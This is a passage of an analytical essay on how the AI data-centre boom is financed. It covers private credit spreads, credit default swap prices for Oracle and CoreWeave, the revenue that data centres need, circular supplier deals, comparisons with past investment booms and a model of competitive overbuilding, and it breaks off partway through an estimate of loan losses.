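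To keep pace with AI investment, private loans to AI companies would have had to grow by $360 billion in little more than a year, which seems very unlikely. Direct lending to companies in all industries came to an estimated $49.77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from a year earlier, according to PitchBook data in DLA Piper's *Private Credit Pulse* (2026). A full year at that rate would come to about $200 billion, well short of $360 billion, though this count appears to be narrower than the one behind the Bulletin. Funds don't seem to be short of money to lend, because direct-lending funds raised $129.15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier. The assumption that private loans to AI companies grow in step with AI investment looks wrong, at least over a year or so.

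Other forecasts are much higher. The Financial Stability Board reports that Morgan Stanley expects private credit to supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion it thinks AI infrastructure will cost between 2025 and 2028. That averages $200 billion a year, five times what the AI companies in PitchBook's data borrowed in 2025. DLA Piper cites bank analysts who expect private credit to eventually contribute about $1 trillion.

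These forecasts cover a different kind of lending. According to the OECD, most of Morgan Stanley's $800 billion would be asset-based finance, meaning loans that rely on a particular asset and the income it earns, such as a data centre and its rent. The borrower would often be a vehicle that PitchBook may not classify as AI. The Bulletin's projection could therefore be about right for the companies in its data and still miss most of what private credit funds lend for AI.

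## Comparing debt prices, share prices and the revenue needed

Aldasoro and colleagues use interest rates from PitchBook's loan records to compare what lenders and shareholders expect from AI. On average, private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over a short-term benchmark and other borrowers 6.1 points. The difference remains statistically insignificant after the researchers account for features such as the loan's size, maturity and collateral and the borrower's location and age. They infer that lenders consider AI loans about as risky as other private loans. But shareholders have bid AI companies up to prices that make sense only if future returns are exceptional. The researchers conclude that either lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders may be overestimating the profits.

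One problem with comparing debt and share prices is that they mostly involve different companies. The borrowers are largely mid-sized technology firms, while the highly valued companies are ones like Nvidia and Microsoft, which have little reason to borrow from a private credit fund. Someone who lends to a small software firm and someone who buys Nvidia shares are betting on different businesses, so their bets can't contradict each other.

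The controls listed for the comparison of spreads don't include a borrower's existing debt or earnings, both of which matter a great deal to a lender. The average spread may also be out of date. Some of the spreads are over Libor, a benchmark that largely ended for dollar loans in mid-2023, so the average seems to include loans from before most of the boom.

### Why lenders and shareholders can both be right

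Lenders and shareholders in the same company don't share its success equally. The best a creditor can hope for is full repayment, as The Business Times points out, while shareholders get whatever is left.

Suppose a company owes $80 million, and its assets are equally likely to turn out to be worth $400 million or $60 million. In the good outcome, lenders receive $80 million and shareholders receive the remaining $320 million. In the bad outcome, lenders receive $60 million and shareholders receive nothing. On average, lenders receive $70 million and shareholders $160 million. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

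| Assets in the good outcome | Assets in the bad outcome | Chance of the good outcome | Lenders expect | Shareholders expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $60 million | 50% | $70 million | $160 million |
| $800 million | $60 million | 50% | $70 million | $360 million |
| $800 million | $40 million | 50% | $60 million | $360 million |
| $400 million | $60 million | 75% | $75 million | $240 million |

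In the second row, the shares are worth more than twice as much as in the first, but the lenders have no reason to change their interest rate. In the third, the shares are just as valuable but the loan is riskier, so a high share price and a high credit spread can both be correct.

Lenders should charge less only in the last row, where success has become more likely. Whether lenders and shareholders disagree therefore depends on why AI shares are expensive. Lenders who still charge an average spread disagree with shareholders if shareholders think failure has become unlikely, but not if shareholders only expect a larger payoff from success. Share prices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and the Bulletin doesn't try to.

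Many AI borrowers depend on strong demand for AI, so their loans could go bad at the same time. A fund should want extra interest for that risk, even if each loan on its own is no riskier than a loan to a dental chain. The equal spreads on AI and other loans suggest that funds weren't charging it.

*AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS Bulletin from July, gives some support to this view. Business development companies had lent around $115 billion to software firms, whose revenue generative AI might threaten, but neither these lenders nor their shareholders had priced that exposure differently. The risk that AI succeeds at the borrowers' expense is almost the opposite of the risk that a data centre stands empty, but the finding still suggests that private lenders were slow to charge for AI risks of any kind. It therefore supports the claim that lenders underestimated the risk better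 than the claim that either they or the shareholders must be wrong.

### Credit prices in 2026

Private loans rarely have a market price, so the best evidence on how lenders' views changed comes from bonds and credit default swaps. A **credit default swap** works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays an annual premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. A 1% premium costs $1 a year for every $100 of debt insured.

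Investors had begun to worry before the Bulletin came out. The average spread on a basket of hyperscaler bonds rose from 0.50 points in September 2025 to 0.78 in early November, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). The worry then seems to have faded. Shivam (2026) reports in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability* that the BIS said in June 2026 that corporate credit spreads had narrowed despite record bond sales by AI-related firms.

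In the autumn, prices changed sharply for some borrowers and hardly at all for others. Reuters compared 110 bonds that fall due between 2029 and 2033, and CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* gives the median rise in spreads over the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
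| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (bonds without collateral) | 5.57 |

CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer company that rents out computing power for AI. It loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. In June it sold bonds at a yield of 9.675%. The yield had climbed to 15% by mid-October, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*, and reached about 17.5% by December. Yet CoreWeave expected to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, about 10 points less, because the loan would have Nvidia chips as collateral, which the lender could seize if CoreWeave defaulted.

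Investors also seem to have judged two data-centre projects largely by their tenants. Spreads rose by 0.61 points on bonds from Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 2.90 points on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave rents.

The premium for insuring the debt of Oracle, the weakest of the five hyperscalers, against default nearly tripled in a year. It was 1.25 points in late November 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025), and 1.44 at the new year. By 15 October 2026 it had reached 2.88, well above the 2008 record of 1.98, according to Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. The German investor page *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* puts it at 3.56 on 25 November. Premiums for stronger companies also set records, but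 at much lower levels. Realtid's *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch* gives October premiums of 1.08 points for Meta and 1.01 for Nvidia.

Reports often turn these premiums into a probability of default. If a default costs lenders half their money, a premium of 10 points is fair when the borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting each year. The chance of a default within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Reuters estimates 64% for a 10-point premium, and CoreWeave's premium has been above 10 points since mid-October.

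The true odds of default are probably lower than swap prices imply, because sellers want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the expected loss. Heavy demand also raises the price. Morgan Stanley thought in 2025 that banks were buying insurance against an Oracle default to protect construction loans for data centres that Oracle would rent. Weekly trading in swaps on seven large technology companies rose from under $2 billion in July 2026 to over $9 billion in September.

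Part of the rise in data centre borrowing costs reflects higher yields across the corporate bond market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* quotes a Morgan Stanley strategist as saying in a podcast that the best-rated data centre bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% in the autumn. The average yield on US corporate bonds also rose, by about 1.2 points to 5.97%, according to Vossos in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*. That leaves perhaps 0.8 points for worries specific to data centres, although the dates don't match exactly and heavy AI borrowing may itself have pushed up yields for everyone.

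In the decade to 2025, companies tended to sell fewer bonds when borrowing costs rose, but in 2026 yields and bond sales rose together. *The AI investment race* models companies that fear losing a race to their rivals, and that fear might well lead a company to keep borrowing as yields rise.

No published market data update the Bulletin's figures of 6.2 and 6.1 points for loans. The only newer evidence comes from individual deals and lenders' comments. The neocloud Volta had to offer a yield above 11% on a $5 billion syndicated loan. James Martin, a strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors were still willing to finance unfinished data centres but wanted "more compensation", according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Bloomberg reported that, according to the Bank of England, some private credit funds had become more selective about AI deals by November.

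Share prices also fell, but not consistently. Major indices lost about 4–6% over three months, and the Bank of England still considered valuations "stretched" on some measures, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The November records for default insurance were set during the best week for shares since 2022.

The autumn selloff partly supports the Bulletin's suggestion that lenders were underestimating the risk, at least for CoreWeave, Oracle and many data centre projects. Larry Holzenthaler, a portfolio manager at Catalyst Funds, thought investors had been too optimistic a few months earlier, though he also considered the selloff an overreaction. Some of the selloff was a response to new information, such as Oracle's notice that it would seek to defer payments if a huge New Mexico data centre were late. Lenders to the four strongest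 hyperscalers hardly changed their view of the risk.

### What $100 billion of data centres must earn

Credit prices reflect what investors believe about future revenue. It is also possible to work out how much revenue the data centres need.

Take $100 billion of data centres, with a quarter of the money in buildings and three quarters in equipment, as in the Bulletin's threefold rule. Assume that buildings last 20 years and equipment five, and that the owner borrows the whole sum at 5.5%, about the average yield on investment-grade bonds worldwide in October 2026. The cost in the first year is:

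- **Buildings:** $25 billion / 20 = $1.25 billion
- **Equipment:** $75 billion / 5 = $15 billion
- **Interest:** 5.5% of $100 billion = $5.5 billion

The total is $21.75 billion. The owner needs this much left after paying for power and staff, and it includes no profit.

Interest falls as the owner repays the debt, so $22 billion a year is slightly too high over the whole period. With equal annual payments, as on a mortgage, the formula for a sum *P*, an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years is:

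*annual payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

That gives $2.1 billion for the buildings and $17.6 billion for the equipment, or $19.7 billion in total. The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Life of the equipment | Cost in the first year | Equal annual payments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $31.8 billion | $29.9 billion |
| 4 years | $25.5 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 5 years | $21.8 billion | $19.7 billion |
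| 6 years | $19.3 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 8 years | $16.1 billion | $13.9 billion |

The interest rate matters much less. Raising it from 5.5% to 7% adds about $1 billion to the equal annual payments, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to four adds almost $4 billion. Even at 15%, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October, the annual payment would be $26.4 billion, less than at 5.5% with chips that last three years. The cost of a data centre therefore depends more on how quickly chips become obsolete than on the autumn rise in yields, although yields matter more to whether a company can borrow at all.

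Electricity adds relatively little to the revenue needed. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, $100 billion buys about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. If the data centres ran at full power all year and paid an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $1.5 billion.

According to Shivam, the BIS annual report forecasts that the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. That is ten times the $100 billion in the example, so they would need to earn roughly $200–220 billion a year from this spending after operating costs. They don't need to earn the full amount yet, because many of the data centres aren't open.

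### What AI earns so far

The clearest sign of demand is what customers pay the AI developers. OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. At that rate, Anthropic would bring in $67 billion a year and the two companies together about $117 billion, a little over half of the $200–220 billion.

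This comparison could err in either direction. The developers also have to pay researchers and cover other costs, so only part of their revenue reaches the owners of data centres. OpenAI's figure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, rather than counting revenue collected over a year, so it would fall quickly if customers used the products less. But hyperscalers also earn money from AI in other ways, such as when Meta uses it to choose which advertisements people see, and much of that money isn't counted as AI revenue.

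Revenue growth matters more than the current total, and it differs between the two developers. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in a single quarter, after rising 140% the quarter before. OpenAI's was roughly flat in October and November and ended the quarter nearly 20% below its internal outlook. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. It also has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet to draw on.

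Microsoft's results look better. Revenue from Azure, its cloud business, was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). The increase is about $10.8 billion a quarter, or $43 billion a year. Microsoft's capital expenditure that quarter was $45.2 billion, an annual rate of $181 billion. If it all went into data centres like those in the example, they would need $36–39 billion a year in revenue. Azure's growth over one year would just cover that, leaving a few billion dollars for power and staff. This is a demanding test because the new revenue comes from data centres that Microsoft built earlier, when it was spending less.

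But Azure also sells a lot of computing unrelated to AI. Microsoft put its AI business at $37 billion a year in the March quarter, up 123%, according to Verdict's *Microsoft reports 23% increase in net income for Q3 FY26 to $31.8bn* (2026). Adding that to the developers' $117 billion would count some revenue twice. When a business pays OpenAI for a service and OpenAI pays Microsoft for the computing behind it, both companies report revenue, but only the business is an outside customer.

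Some forecasts are much gloomier. The research firm Gartner expects data centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while businesses and consumers spend only $3.6 trillion on AI. Even that spending would require very fast growth, because it averages $720 billion a year over five years, about six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together.

### How a supplier can pay for its own sales

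Revenue is also harder to interpret when the seller has financed the buyer. In February 2026 Amazon announced it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion initially and the rest subject to conditions. Under the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026).

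If OpenAI spreads the additional $100 billion evenly, it will pay Amazon $12.5 billion a year. Take the extreme case, in which Amazon invests the full $50 billion at the start and OpenAI spends it only on this contract:

| | First four years | Last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue Amazon reports from the added contract | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Amazon's own money coming back | $50 billion | $0 |
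| Money from elsewhere | $0 | $50 billion |

Amazon reports the same revenue in both periods, but in the first, no outside money has arrived to pay for the data centres. Amazon records its $50 billion as an investment rather than a cost, so the payment to OpenAI doesn't reduce Amazon's operating profit, while the sales to OpenAI increase it. Amazon has provided the computing, and its OpenAI shares may turn out to be valuable. But the sales don't yet prove that anyone outside the two companies wants to pay for the computing.

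Amazon's investment mixes with the other money in OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI could pay Amazon with subscribers' money and use Amazon's investment for salaries, so an outsider can't work out exactly how much of Amazon's revenue comes from its own investment.

In BIS Bulletin 137, published in October 2026, five economists led by Jon Frost measured how common such links are. They studied 1,246 AI companies and found that 55.2% of the money these companies received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies, according to Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* ("AI finances 55% of itself in a closed circuit"). That headline is misleading, because an AI company can invest in another without selling it anything. Deals in which investor and recipient also traded with each other made up 46.4% of the value of investment between AI companies, or about 26% of all the money received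 (46.4% of 55.2%).

Even 26% probably overstates how much money returns to investors through sales, because the economists count an entire funding round even if only one of its ten investors also sells to the company. Still, such ties are more common in AI than elsewhere. Financing accompanies 15.2% of relationships between customers and suppliers in AI computing and infrastructure, while in a broad sample of American companies, one partner owns a stake in the other in only 3.3% of them.

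A supplier can also agree to buy from its own customer. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The contract was initially worth $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032. If Nvidia has to buy much of that capacity, CoreWeave will report the purchases as revenue, even though they happened because outside demand was too weak.

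### The case for these deals

Suppliers have good reasons to finance customers. A company that sells computing power can see how much of it a customer uses, and so how fast the customer is growing, long before a bank could. It may therefore invest when an outsider would refuse or ask for too much in return. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* similarly argues that a supplier already knows a customer's ability to pay, which an outside lender would have to spend money to find out.

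Scarcity is another reason for these deals. A developer that can't get chips or data centre space can't serve its customers. Selling a stake to a supplier helps the developer secure priority access, and the supplier gets a steadier buyer. Sometimes the buyer invests in the supplier instead, as when a company invests in a maker of memory chips during a shortage. In the blog post *When the Central Bank of Central Banks Sounds the AI Alarm*, Dowd is generally worried about these deals but also accepts that scarce inputs and the large sums needed before revenue arrives are legitimate reasons for them.

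The defence is strongest where outside revenue is large compared with the money from suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, more than the two investments together. It also raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. The two investments can therefore account for little of what Anthropic now buys, although it has support from other suppliers, including a large commitment from Broadcom to backstop its leases of chips and equipment.

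The defence is weaker for OpenAI but still reasonable. Amazon's full $50 billion would equal a year of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate. But OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, at the end of March, so its sales to customers appear to have doubled in eight months despite the recent stall.

Some of the large figures in AI deals are not cash and should be kept separate in this comparison. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake of about 27% in OpenAI at $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Neither figure was new money for OpenAI, because the first is an estimate of what existing shares are worth and the second is a promise of future purchases. For many other deals, the comparison isn't possible. In its annual report, the BIS describes their terms as "typically poorly disclosed" and warns that borrowers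 may pledge the same asset more than once, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

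## Comparing the AI boom with earlier investment booms

Nobody knows yet whether AI will earn enough to pay for the data centres, so economists look at what followed earlier investment booms. BIS economists made two comparisons with those booms in 2026. In January Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the rise in AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". In July Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul wrote in *The AI investment race* that the build-out was "on track to outgrow every previous episode" only three years in, according to The Business Times. Both statements can be true because the first measures investment against the size of the economy and the second measures it against its own low point before the boom.

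### The Bulletin's six earlier booms

The table lists the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues chose. The last column shows the size of each boom divided by its length, using three years for AI.

| Boom | Years | Investment counted | Size, % of GDP | Rise per year, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, mining | 2005–12 | Private business investment in mining | Over 5 | Over 0.7 |
| Japan, commercial property | 1984–91 | All private non-residential investment | Over 5 | Over 0.7 |
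| US, dot-com | 1994–2000 | Information processing equipment and software | About 2 | 0.3 |
| US, shale | 2003–14 | Exploration, shafts and wells | About 1 | 0.1 |
| US, oil | 1974–81 | Exploration, shafts and wells | Shown only in a chart | – |
| Canada, oil | 2004–12 | Mineral exploration and evaluation | Shown only in a chart | – |
| US, AI | 2020s, unfinished | Data centres and IT factories | About 1 | 0.3 |

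AI investment in mid-2025 looked similar in size to the shale boom, but its pace was closer to that of the dot-com boom. If dot-com investment grew steadily, it too had reached only about 1% of GDP after three years. AI investment looks small in the size comparison because the AI boom is unfinished and the earlier booms are complete.

The series also differ in breadth. The Japanese one is meant to capture a commercial property boom, but it counts factories and machinery as well as offices and shops. Bank of America Institute puts the closest American equivalent, total non-residential investment including the government's, at 17.7% of GDP, only slightly above its long-term average. The AI boom would therefore barely show in a series as broad as Japan's, presumably because other kinds of investment have been weak. The Canadian series probably understates that country's boom, because it counts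 mineral exploration but apparently not the construction of mines or oil sands plants.

### What the 1% for AI includes

The Bulletin describes its 1% figure in two ways. When measuring AI investment, it describes 1% as the level of spending on data centres and factories, including servers, in mid-2025. In the historical comparison, it describes 1% as a rise, and the chart notes mention only construction.

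It makes little difference whether the spending figure measures a level or an increase, because the spending's contribution to growth, discussed earlier, implies that nearly all of it is new.

Leaving out equipment would matter more. Data centre construction alone was a little over 0.1% of GDP in mid-2025, and adding 0.5% for factories gives about 0.6%, well short of the shale boom. The 1% figure is therefore right only if it includes equipment, so the note to the chart is probably incomplete. Including equipment is also the better choice because the dot-com series consists entirely of equipment and software.

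The dot-com comparison is still uneven because it compares purchases of computers and software by every American company with spending on data centres and chip factories alone. A fairer comparison would use the same series for both booms and count only the increase in spending. Epoch AI does part of this by counting only above-trend spending on computers. It then adds data centre construction and networking equipment. Furman's similar calculation, described earlier, gives 1.3% of GDP for the third quarter of 2026.

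Repeating the Bulletin's method with 2026 data gives 1.3–1.8%. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects about 2% for the year. AI has therefore overtaken the shale boom and come close to the dot-com boom, in about four years rather than six. It is still less than half the size of the Japanese and Australian booms. The description "not particularly large" remains defensible, but it is less reassuring than it was in January, because Aldasoro and colleagues found that the dot-com boom had the worst aftermath of the six booms.

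### What happened when the booms ended

GDP growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. Aldasoro and colleagues also compare growth over the five years after each boom with growth during it and find little evidence of a lasting increase.

Six cases are too few for the average to mean much, and even the ranking depends on how one calculates the drop in growth. In the annual US accounts, growth fell by three points, from an average of about 4% in 1994–2000 to about 1% in 2001. But it fell by more than four points after the oil boom, from an average of about 2.5% in 1974–81 to −1.8% in 1982. The Bulletin may use quarterly data or date the end of the booms differently.

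Most of these slowdowns also had other causes. Before the 1982 recession, the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to very high levels to stop inflation. Japan's land prices collapsed in the early 1990s and left its banks with bad loans for years. In 2001 share prices were falling, and the September 11 attacks came in the middle of the downturn.

By a rough calculation, little of the 2001 slowdown came directly from IT investment. This investment had risen by 2% of GDP over six years, adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. If it had merely stopped rising, growth would have slowed by 0.3 points. If a quarter of the rise had also been reversed within a year, growth would have slowed by another 0.5 points, for a total of 0.8. Growth actually slowed by about three points, so most of the slowdown must have had other causes, including the fall in share prices.

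This weakens the Bulletin's case for calling the risks moderate, which relies partly on the boom's size relative to GDP. That size limits the direct effect of a bust but is a poor guide to the indirect effects. Aldasoro and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they warn that a large stock market correction could make the fallout worse than one would expect from earlier booms.

The finding about lasting growth has a different flaw, because it uses growth during the boom as the baseline. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year before a boom, 3% during it and 2.5% afterwards. The boom has permanently raised growth by half a percentage point, but the Bulletin's measure would show a fall of half a point. Five years may also be too short to show the gains. According to Econofact, railways and the internet did little for overall productivity in the short to medium term, although the returns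 were eventually sizeable.

The comparison also depends on the choice of booms. Four of the six were in mining or oil, where investment follows commodity prices, and only the dot-com boom was about a new technology. The list also leaves out investment waves that passed without a crash. USC Marshall names the cloud-computing surge of the 2010s among several waves of "seemingly excessive investment" that created the infrastructure for later growth. Including such cases would probably show a milder average aftermath.

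### Why the July study finds a record

*Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report, draws on a draft of the July study and charts investment in five technology booms. It shows each boom's yearly investment as a multiple of the level in the year before the boom took off.

| Boom | Low point | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Canal mania | 1835 | US spending on canal construction |
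| Railway mania | 1843 | All investment in Britain, adjusted for inflation |
| Roaring Twenties | 1921 | All US private fixed investment |
| Dot-com boom | 1995 | US information processing equipment and software |
| AI boom | 2023 | Capital expenditure of AI hyperscalers |

The dot-com boom is the only earlier episode that appears in both this list and the Bulletin's.

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year, a rate that produces a nearly fivefold increase in three years (1.7³ ≈ 4.9). But the AI series covers only a handful of companies, while those for the railway mania and the 1920s cover a whole country's investment, which can hardly grow that fast. If railways made up a tenth of British investment and grew tenfold while everything else stayed the same, total investment would rise from 100 to 190, and a chart of this kind would show a multiple of only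 1.9. The comparison with canals is fairer because that series is also narrow.

The two BIS comparisons can both be right. IT investment rose by about 2 percentage points to a peak of a little under 5% of GDP in 2000, so it must have started near 3%, and its share of GDP grew by a factor of only about 1.7. If spending on a new technology rises from 0.25% of GDP to 1.25%, its share grows fivefold but increases by only 1 percentage point, half the increase during the dot-com boom.

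Some press coverage confused the boom's growth with its size. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) reported that the BIS had shown the scale of the AI boom "dwarfed past bubbles", including railways and the internet. The chart shows faster growth from a low base, which doesn't establish that the boom is larger.

The share of GDP is better for estimating how much demand the economy would lose directly if construction stopped, while the multiple is better for judging strain within the industry. Companies in a sector that has grown fivefold in three years have had little time to learn what customers will pay for, and their suppliers may have expanded to serve orders that won't last. For lenders, comparing the investment with the revenue it has to earn is more useful than either measure.

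The BIS also draws a lesson from the four earlier technology booms, each of which began with a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and ended in an economy-wide recession. But these booms are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often a technology boom leads to a bust.

### How a race leads to too much investment

The July study includes some history, but most of it models why companies might overbuild even if each acts sensibly. Rungcharoenkitkul treats AI as a contest in which the whole industry's investment drives progress, but most of the revenue goes to a few winners. The model builds on earlier economic research on such contests, and *The AI investment race* cites Clark and Riis's 1996 paper on contests with several winners.

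A simpler contest, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Two companies, A and B, compete for one dominant position. If they invest *X* billion dollars between them, the winner earns 40√*X* billion after running costs, so quadrupling the investment doubles the revenue. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the total investment. If A invests *a* and B invests *b*, then:

*A's expected profit = a/(a + b) × 40√(a + b) − a*

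The table gives the expected profits, in billions of dollars, when each company invests either $200 billion or $450 billion.

| | B invests 200 | B invests 450 |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests 200** | A 200, B 200 | A 114, B 256 |
| **A invests 450** | A 256, B 114 | A 150, B 150 |

A and B each expect to earn more by investing $450 billion, whatever the other does. Both therefore invest that amount and expect to earn $150 billion each, although they would have expected $200 billion each if both had held back.

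The extra investment is profitable for the investor partly because it takes revenue from the rival. When both have invested $200 billion, another dollar from A raises the industry's revenue by $1, which only covers the cost. But A's expected revenue rises by $1.50, because B's falls by 50 cents. A keeps investing until another dollar raises its own expected revenue by only $1. At that point, the dollar adds just 67 cents to the industry's revenue.

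In this example, the companies invest $900 billion when $400 billion would have been best for them together, or 2.25 times as much. If revenue rises in proportion to *X* to the power *e*, the general formula for two companies is:

*investment in the race / best investment = ((1 + e) / 2e)^(1/(1 − e))*

The example uses *e* = 0.5. The ratio is 1.9 with *e* = 0.7, where revenue responds more strongly to extra capacity, and 3.0 with *e* = 0.3. Companies overbuild more when extra capacity adds little revenue.

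The July study reports the same pattern. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under conservative assumptions, and about three times the efficient amount if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer additional purchases. About a third of the investment is excess under the first estimate, and about two thirds under the second. This is a wide range for policymakers, and it depends on how customers will respond to prices for services that are still changing quickly.

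### Why a bigger boom is easier to disappoint

Overbuilding also leaves less room for error. In the example, an investment of $400 billion brings in $800 billion if AI does as well as the companies hope, so it breaks even if AI earns half of that. An investment of $900 billion brings in $1,200 billion, so AI has to earn three quarters of that for the investment to break even.

| Combined investment | Profit if AI earns as hoped | Profit if AI earns half |
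|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $400 billion | $0 |
| $900 billion | $300 billion | −$300 billion |

Rungcharoenkitkul calls this a rising "productivity bar". The BIS annual report applies his model to total AI investment of $2–4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In its bad scenario, productivity is 50% lower than expected and some of the financing arrangements fail. The more the companies have invested, the smaller their surplus after capital expenditure and debt payments, and the surplus can turn negative.

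Debt makes the contest riskier. Suppose each company has $200 billion of its own and must borrow the other $250 billion. If A refuses to borrow while B goes ahead, A's expected profit is $114 billion instead of $150 billion. A cautious company therefore falls behind a bolder one, which fits Rungcharoenkitkul's view that the competition behind the overbuilding also favors fragile financing.

Borrowing can also make the race more attractive than it should be. If A has no other business and loses, its shareholders lose their $200 billion and the lenders lose the rest. Ignoring interest, A has an even chance of gaining $750 billion or losing $200 billion, so its expected profit rises from $150 billion to $275 billion. Lenders who understood the risk would ask A to repay $500 billion if it won, to make up for receiving nothing if it lost. A's expected profit would then fall back to $150 billion.

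The extent to which debt distorts the race therefore depends on whether lenders charge for the risk. The near-equal spreads on private loans, discussed earlier, are some reason to worry, although they mostly concern companies smaller than those at the centre of the race.

In a bust, companies with too much debt may have to sell their equipment. AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which would probably be short of money at the same time. Prices would fall further, and the study finds that the resulting losses grow with debt. It also finds that rushing to invest early to gain a head start makes a bust more likely. According to the study, one company's failure can spread to others through their financial ties, especially when a few companies dominate the network.

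### What would weaken the result

The study's conclusion depends on a few winners taking most of the revenue and on heavy investment improving a company's chance of becoming one of them. If a company with fewer data centres could earn just as much through better software, there would be less reason to race to invest. No single winner has emerged, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue on a similar scale, but the study allows for several dominant positions. Its conclusion would be weaker if companies well behind the leaders could also make good money.

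The two-company example assumes that the companies capture all of AI's value, leaving no extra benefit for customers. If AI were worth 50% more to society than the companies earned from it, the best investment for society would be $900 billion, the same amount the race produces. The study's estimate of overbuilding also depends on the assumed size of these wider benefits, because it compares investment with the social return. Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that potential demand is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion.

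The hyperscalers also differ from company A because they have other businesses. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could lose the AI race and still repay their debts from advertising, shopping or office software. They can also cut future orders when they see weak demand, though they are still bound by the contracts they have already signed. The model's account of fragile financing fits Oracle and the neoclouds better.

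The model also partly depends on the historical comparison. According to the BIS annual report, its calibration for the scenarios draws on evidence from past technology booms as well as AI deals. If those booms were unusually destructive, the model will tend to make an AI bust look destructive too. The estimated size of the losses may therefore depend on this evidence, but the result that companies overbuild doesn't, because it follows from the contest itself.

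The assets also differ in how long they last. Railway track and fibre-optic cable were still useful decades after investors had lost their money. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that more than half of AI capital expenditure has gone on servers and chips that become obsolete within a few years, so an AI bust might leave less behind.

But short-lived equipment also means that a glut would clear faster. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing capacity and companies own 150, which matches the study's lower estimate of overbuilding. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, 30 units wear out each year, and the excess is gone in about 20 months. If companies own 300 units, clearing the excess takes a little over three years. A railway network with a 50% excess and a fifty-year life would need almost 17 years. However,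 nobody would need to buy new chips during the 20 months it takes to clear a 50% excess of computing capacity, so chipmakers could lose most of their AI sales even if demand for AI never fell.

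## Tracing who would bear the losses

The Bulletin gives three reasons for its view that the risks "appear moderate". AI investment was small compared with several earlier booms, the average private credit fund had only about 5% of its lending in AI, and most of these funds lock in their investors' money for roughly as long as their loans last. The first reason covers only the direct effect of a bust on GDP, and the other two cover only private credit funds. A better way to judge the risk is to trace how losses would spread through the system if AI customers spent far less than expected, hyperscalers cut their orders and weaker borrowers stopped paying.

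### The direct loss on private loans

If companies that owe 30% of the Bulletin's $200 billion default, and lenders recover half of that money, the loss is:

*$200 billion × 30% × 50% = $30 billion*

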